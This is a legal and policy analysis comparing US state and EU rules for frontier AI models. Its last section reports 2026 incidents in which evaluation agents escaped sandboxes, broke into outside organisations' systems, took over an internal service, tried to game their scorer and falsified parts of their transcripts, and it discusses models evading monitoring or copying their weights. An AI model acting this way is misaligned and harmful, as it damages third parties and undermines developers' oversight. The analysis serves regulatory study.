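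In the EU, the original developer already has duties for its model. The second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original computation, which here is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company's 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training is well under the first limit but over the second, so whether it has a provider's duties could depend on whether the original developer disclosed its figure.

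Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a bigger gap. The EU does not count the computation used to train the larger model. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, even if the model learns much of what the larger one can do. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. The amended version's definition of frontier models does not mention distillation.

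### Does more computation mean more danger?

The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It prefers this measure for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must similarly consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test of dangerous abilities does worse on all three points, and developers can't run one before the model exists.

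The main problem with these thresholds is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and better methods halve the necessary computation every year. After three years, a developer could produce the same ability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, and more companies could afford to train one. Neither threshold counts the computation used to run a finished model, although giving a model more time on a problem can also improve its results.

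A specialised model can fall outside the rules however much computation it uses. The Commission gives the examples of models trained only to play chess or predict the weather. By the same logic, a model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not count as general-purpose, or as a foundation model in California, even if it could help someone design a virus.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the largest models usually acquire a new ability first. In the example, developers would have to examine the first dangerous model, and legislators would have two years before a model at California's threshold could match it. That warning helps only if someone uses it. SB 53's yearly review produces recommendations, which the legislature has to act on. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself, and Pinsent Masons reads the Act as requiring it to do so when necessary. LexisNexis'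 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and that work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority.

Updates could make the problem worse if they only track the most advanced models. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to change as models improve. California's review is also meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, even if it may be far behind the best models by then. The arrival of more capable models would not justify relaxing the rules, though better defences might.

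Computation therefore works best as a first filter that determines who has to test for dangerous abilities. The EU can designate smaller models, which partly makes up for the dangerous ones the filter misses. SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

### What revenue limits miss

A revenue limit protects small companies from costs that only large ones can easily bear. It is also practical, because companies already calculate their revenue and an authority can check it in their accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $400 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and earn $40 million in its first year. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, the start-up would be a frontier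 developer in California but not a large one, and would avoid the heavier duties.

New York's original law would have counted this start-up as a "large developer", because the test was whether a company had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue limit. The original test seems better suited to a law about catastrophic harm, because spending on training shows whether a company can build a powerful model. Revenue shows whether a company can pay for compliance, but one that can spend $400 million on a single model can probably afford a safety assessment too.

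The revenue threshold also takes effect with a delay. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, though its model could have been dangerous since release.

The best defence of the limit is that few companies can afford to train at this scale, and most of them earn far more than $500 million or belong to a group that does. If so, the limit exempts almost nobody at present, but it also does little to protect small companies, most of which never come near 10^26 operations. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

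### Harm that is gradual or not physical

The state definitions leave out separate harms that add up to a large total. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and each year its bad medical advice kills one in a million of them. That is 500 deaths a year, ten times the figure in SB 53, but each death is a separate incident, and the model has done none of the three listed things.

The single-incident rule is useful because it reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for cases that need special precautions. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to more than 50 deaths a year, even if it saves many more lives than that, so without the rule almost every popular model could count as a catastrophic risk. Product liability and medical regulation are better suited to the chatbot. The rule is less convincing where one cause produces many losses. If copies of a model stole $20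 million from each of 60 banks, the total would be $1.2 billion, but it isn't clear whether this would count as one incident or 60, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident".

Definitions based on injuries and property damage can miss political harm. A model that helped a government deceive its citizens for years might make it impossible to hold a fair election again, without injuring more than 50 people or destroying any property in one event. The EU definition can cover this, both as harmful manipulation and as harm to society as a whole, but it gives developers less guidance. A company can test whether a model helps with a pathogen, but it is much less clear how to test whether a model is slowly damaging democracy, or what result would count as failing.

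Loss of control can also be irreversible before it does any damage. Suppose a model copies its weights to servers that its developer can't reach, and the copies then do nothing for a year. It may never be possible to delete them all. SB 53's definition applies if mass casualties are a foreseeable result, so a developer has to consider that possibility beforehand. But a developer that believed the copies would stay harmless could conclude that there was no catastrophic risk. There is good reason not to rely on that belief, because the developer couldn't recall the copies if it turned out to be wrong.

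Legislators could keep their figures and close this last gap by treating the uncontrolled spread of a frontier model as catastrophic in itself. SB 53 already does something similar. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

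## What must developers of frontier models do?

California, New York and Illinois mostly let the developer of a frontier model write its own safety rules, but require it to publish and follow them. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, but lets them choose much of the method.

State law places the heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, but smaller ones must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

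### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. They called their approach "trust but verify". As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explained in November 2026, the state trusts AI companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them because the companies have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can later use the evidence to write better laws.

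SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

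Singer, Bateman and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, but they call the law a critical first step. Some people involved in their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the California agency that receives incident reports, while a member of the report's advisory group works at OpenAI.

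### The safety framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must publish the framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

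The law requires developers to describe their practices but sets no minimum standard for them. For example, a developer has to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risk. It might be enough to say that it hires them only when its own staff are unsure. The New York State Senate text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same topics. New York's regulator could therefore reject a vague answer more easily, but it couldn't demand a better safeguard.

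Illinois requires a framework covering California's ten topics, but not until 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Other parts of the Illinois General Assembly text have no such delay. A large developer that releases a model in 2027 therefore seems to need a summary of risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This probably won't matter much, because most affected companies will already have a framework for California.

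In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of them: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns these into detailed commitments, including a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers that don't follow the Code can use a different method but must show that it is adequate.

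### Tests and the decision to continue

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices make a pathogen. It asks two groups of volunteers to attempt a harmless substitute task, one group with the model and one without. The developer has promised in its framework not to release a model that raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The success rate is 5% without the model and 12% with it, an increase of 7 points, so the developer can release the model.

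The three state laws require the developer to define thresholds, describe how it assesses them and consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. They do not prescribe this experiment or the 10-point limit, so another developer could choose an easier test or a limit of 30 points.

If the next model raises the success rate to 20%, the increase is 15 points. The developer could hold the model back, or add safeguards until a new test gives an acceptable result. It could also raise its limit to 20 points. SB 53 allows that, but the developer must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. It seems the developer could change the limit, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The report it publishes at release would still have to summarise the test results, so an attentive reader might notice the problem sooner.

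Releasing the model without changing the limit would break the law, because the developer would be violating its own framework. A strict framework therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

The EU rules go further. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model meets them. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could still conclude that a 20-point limit leaves too much risk. The three state laws give their regulators no comparable basis for rejecting the limit.

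### A withdrawn pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

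A serious argument for the change is that if one company pauses and the others continue, the pause may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But companies are most likely to face this problem when competition is close, which is also when they are under the most pressure to cut corners, so a pledge that lapses then offers little protection.

SB 53 binds a company to a pledge only while the pledge is in its published framework. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must explain the change. Customers, journalists and legislators can criticise the explanation, but the law gives the state no power to reject the new version.

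A statute that set the same stopping condition for every developer would weaken the competitive argument, since no company covered by it would have to pause alone. The condition would be hard to choose, because legislators could easily pick a test that measures the wrong ability or becomes obsolete in a year. One compromise, which none of the three states has adopted, would let companies design the tests but require a regulator's consent before they weaken a threshold.

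### Securing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. All three state laws therefore require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and staff. As with testing, the laws set no minimum level of security.

The Code calls for a "Security Goal". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the goal must state which attackers the developer intends to keep out, including outside criminals and insiders. This makes a company's security easier to judge. If the goal covers criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, the AI Office knows to ask what would happen if such a service attacked.

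### Reports before release

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check claims more easily.

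A developer can publish the report when it releases the model, so the public may have no time to respond. In the EU, companies that sign the Code send a more detailed Model Report to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. This gives the AI Office some warning, but the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers can black out parts of the documents they publish under the state laws. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is necessary, because a precise account of how a model helped novices with a pathogen might also help an attacker. But the developer makes the first decision about what to hide, and in California and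 New York nobody outside the company routinely compares the published version with the full one.

### Models used inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code for its successor. During that time, the model could cause harm by getting around the company's monitoring.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Under New York's law, developers need the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. The summaries are confidential in all three states.

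This duty covers "any assessment", so the state receives information only if the developer assesses the risk. The framework must explain how the developer assesses it, but the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to do so. A quarterly summary could also be out of date when it arrives. If a model starts to automate much of the company's research in the first week of January, the state might not hear about it until the end of March. Singer, Bateman and colleagues warn that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

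The AI Act is less clearly suited to this stage. The Code's commitments on incidents cover the model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and a company could keep its most capable model entirely in-house.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

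When the reporting period starts matters as well as how long it lasts. Suppose staff find strong evidence on a Monday that a model has deceived the company's monitoring in a way that counts as an incident, and an investigation confirms it ten days later. New York and Illinois would require a report by Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it only "discovered" the incident when the investigation ended, which would move the deadline to 25 days after that Monday.

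An early report may be wrong, but all three states let developers amend it. They also require developers to report an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Companies have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must keep sending updates until they resolve the incident.

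Under the state deadlines, the government receives incident reports, but the public may not see the information in them because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because there are only a few frontier developers, even an anonymous description might identify the company, so the agencies may have to leave out many details that outside researchers would need.

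### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can tell the state that a published framework is untrue. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

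An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The main weakness of the whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the safety team qualifies, but a data-centre technician who notices that someone has falsified a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside contractors probably don't qualify.

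The bill that the Illinois Senate sent to the House contained whistleblower protections similar to California's, but not its special rules on proof and legal fees. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

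### Audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a yearly independent audit. A large frontier developer must hire a third party to check its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

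The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit of the invented developer with the pathogen test could establish whether the company ran the experiment, reported the 7-point increase correctly and applied its own limit. That would answer much of the objection that nobody verifies compliance. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and met the related reporting duties. If the company had set its limit at 50 points, the auditor could find full compliance without deciding whether that limit was sensible.

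It is also unclear how much of the audit the state will see. The attorney general can ask for the report, but the law gives access "with redactions". Another provision protects unredacted copies that state officials hold, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law leaves them out. The delay was meant to give auditors time to grow as an industry, which the California State Assembly committee called "nascent". Illinois has chosen 2028. If six companies need audits that year and three firms can do them, each auditor will have about two clients, and losing one would halve its business. That would put auditors under pressure to please their clients, even with success fees banned. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or by limiting how long a company can keep the same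 one.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Registration alone wouldn't produce good tests, though it would help the state identify bad auditors.

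Waiting for the auditing profession to mature also has drawbacks, because auditors learn by auditing and few firms will train specialists before anyone has to hire them. Early audits may catch simple failures, such as a test that never took place, even if auditors can't yet judge the hardest scientific questions.

### Penalties and enforcement

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
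|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office, before release |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
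| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; state financial regulator for filings | Attorney general; emergency management agency for filings | European Commission |

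A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for that company would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. If delaying a launch costs $5 million a day, a five-hour delay costs more than one $1 million penalty. The state could count several violations, and an enforcement action would damage the company's reputation, but the $1 million penalty alone is a weak deterrent for the largest developers.

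Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information, but the main penalty clauses in all three states name only large developers. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a very powerful model could miss the deadline for reporting an incident without facing a penalty under those clauses, though other laws might apply.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file and update a statement of their ownership and contact details and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement gives officials someone to contact but contains no safety information.

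New York's regulator is potentially the strongest of the three. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider requiring more reporting, such as additional details after an incident. The office could fix some weaknesses without waiting for the legislature.

There isn't much enforcement to learn from yet. By December 2026, SB 53 had applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect. The Commission had gained its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls only four months earlier. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An information request can be valuable even if no fine follows, because the Commission can compare a company's Model Report with its internal test results.

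### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Tam presents it as reflecting the administration's preference for industry-led safeguards. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and pre-release testing, but none has become law.

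The Accord could spread outside audits beyond Illinois if the companies keep their word. It might also have some indirect legal effect, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore break California law by falsely telling the public it had appointed an independent auditor, though not by openly abandoning the Accord.

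### Paperwork and cost

A critic could reasonably describe much of this as paperwork, since a developer can publish a complete framework, file every summary on time and still have poor safeguards. According to ARI, even Newsom, who signed SB 53, said that it "does a little, not enough".

Requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks can change what they do. Before SB 53, a company could ignore its published safety policy with little legal risk, but now it can face a penalty. Researchers can also compare companies' thresholds and see when a company weakens a promise. These benefits depend on specific promises, and a framework that says only that the company will take "appropriate measures" gives an attorney general very little to enforce.

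Before New York amended the RAISE Act, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that poorly designed rules could drive innovation elsewhere. It objected in particular that the act would hold developers liable for what other people did with their models. The amended version creates no private right to sue and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

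Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm briefing, calls some provisions a "marked departure" from California's and describes the law as another unique state standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the differences meaningful but minor compared with what the laws share. A developer can avoid most of the conflict over incident reports by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere. It can also reuse its framework, and it can use the technical document that usually accompanies a new model as the transparency report.

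OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. The companies' support suggests that the largest developers find annual audits acceptable, though they may also prefer rules that they already mostly follow and that let them set the standard.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The three state laws allow developers to follow a federal rule instead only for incident reporting, and only if the state recognises that rule as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, so a federal rule without them would not let companies avoid the state's requirements.

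## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about these rules?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the largest of these breaches.

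### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents in a "sandbox", an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and limited internal data. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

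Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' records. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

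OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, nine days after the compromise began and four days after Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the evaluation but advised that the run did not have to stop. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

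The account of those warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, starting in April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the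 exercise.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose passwords it then used to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better.

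Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened, but within a week of Anthropic finding it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so neither would have reported a breach under a rule that relied on victims to do so.

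The Australian incident also took about three months to become public. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 23 September. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the UK's AI minister later said the agent had accessed information it was not authorised to see. The portal may not have contained individual patients' records, and it is unclear how much harm the access did.

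### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- there is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", in the words quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025);
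- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third apply only if someone is hurt. The second requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported anything close to that. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore be reportable only as deception.

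The law clearly covers unreleased models, because it defines a frontier model by its training computation, whether or not it has been released. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, also requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the unreleased model that drove most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. This suggests that it was a frontier model, but the description gives no figure to compare with the threshold of 10^26 operations.

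It is less clear whether an incident during an evaluation counts. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its item on deception, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", such as a test that tries to get a model to lie to its developer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exclusion more broadly, saying the law covers incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could argue that it does, because a hacking test with the safeguards off encourages models to get around controls.

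The element of deception is also open to argument. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and staff would use the same transcripts to learn what the agents had done. A court would have to decide whether falsifying transcripts to fool the scorer counts as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring.

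Even if it does, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and expects attackers to copy the method. It also says the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about models that a company runs internally without those protections.

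At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the remarks quoted, neither official explained which requirement the hack did not meet. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on falsified transcripts. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

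Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic says its models misunderstood their situation and did not deceive the company. If that is accurate, SB 53 did not require a report, even though the malicious software reached 15 real systems.

### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

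An incident can therefore count even if nobody is hurt. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and none of the three accounts suggests that it was. The item on fundamental rights is more likely to apply, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. If the database that Claude reached held personal data about people in the EU, its exposure might qualify. It is debatable whether copying private code is serious harm to property, since the owner still has the code. The Code of Practice settles part of this for companies that have signed it, because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

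The definition has no exception for evaluations, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. That seems to exclude OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never intended to release. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape probably doesn't count as such a trial.

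The exclusion fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because it was already on sale. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and that others read or copied small amounts of protected data. If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it might have had to report those agents' part in the attack but not the larger part played by the unreleased model. Release is a poor test of whether a breach should be reported to an authority, because Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether or not the models involved had been released.

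### What a wider definition would catch

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. His claim is reasonable, because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and did not require an injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk. Governor Newsom's office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

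A very broad definition, though, could easily cause officials to miss important reports. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. If the companies had to report 20,000 of them and an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or well over two years of one person's work.

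One narrower option is to require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. All three incidents would qualify, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But the rule would miss failures that stay inside the company, such as the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. That discovery was probably the most useful warning of all.

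The UK does not require AI incidents to be reported, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies as a gap. In October the government announced plans for reporting "serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Because the plans include near misses, they could cover the events of 5 July, depending on which organisations the rules apply to.

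### Overseeing agents that work for hours

The UK's AI minister told Parliament in a written statement on 7 September that operators had left the agents to work for hours or days with little or no human involvement (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*, HCWS314). The operators could have approved each action, used software to alert a person to suspicious ones, or set limits in advance. Article 14 of the AI Act would not normally require any of these, because a general-purpose agent under test is not a high-risk system. SB 53 leaves the choice to the developer.

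Approving every action causes far more delay than investigating only alerts. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents for ten hours, each agent takes 600 actions, and 20 people are available to review them. The figures below are invented and assume one minute to approve an action, ten minutes to investigate an alert, and one alert per 1,000 actions.

| Arrangement | Human work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 12,000 hours | About 15 working weeks |
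| Software monitors, and a person checks alerts | 120 hours | Up to about six hours, for agents that trigger an alert |
| Limits set in advance | Two days of checking before the start | Two days, then none during the run |

Approving every action puts a human in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, but few companies would accept a 15-week delay for a ten-hour test. Reviewers who approve one action a minute for weeks would probably miss a lot. A company could instead require approval only for rare actions with outside effects, such as publishing software or contacting a new outside computer. If each agent requested one such approval, each reviewer would need an hour.

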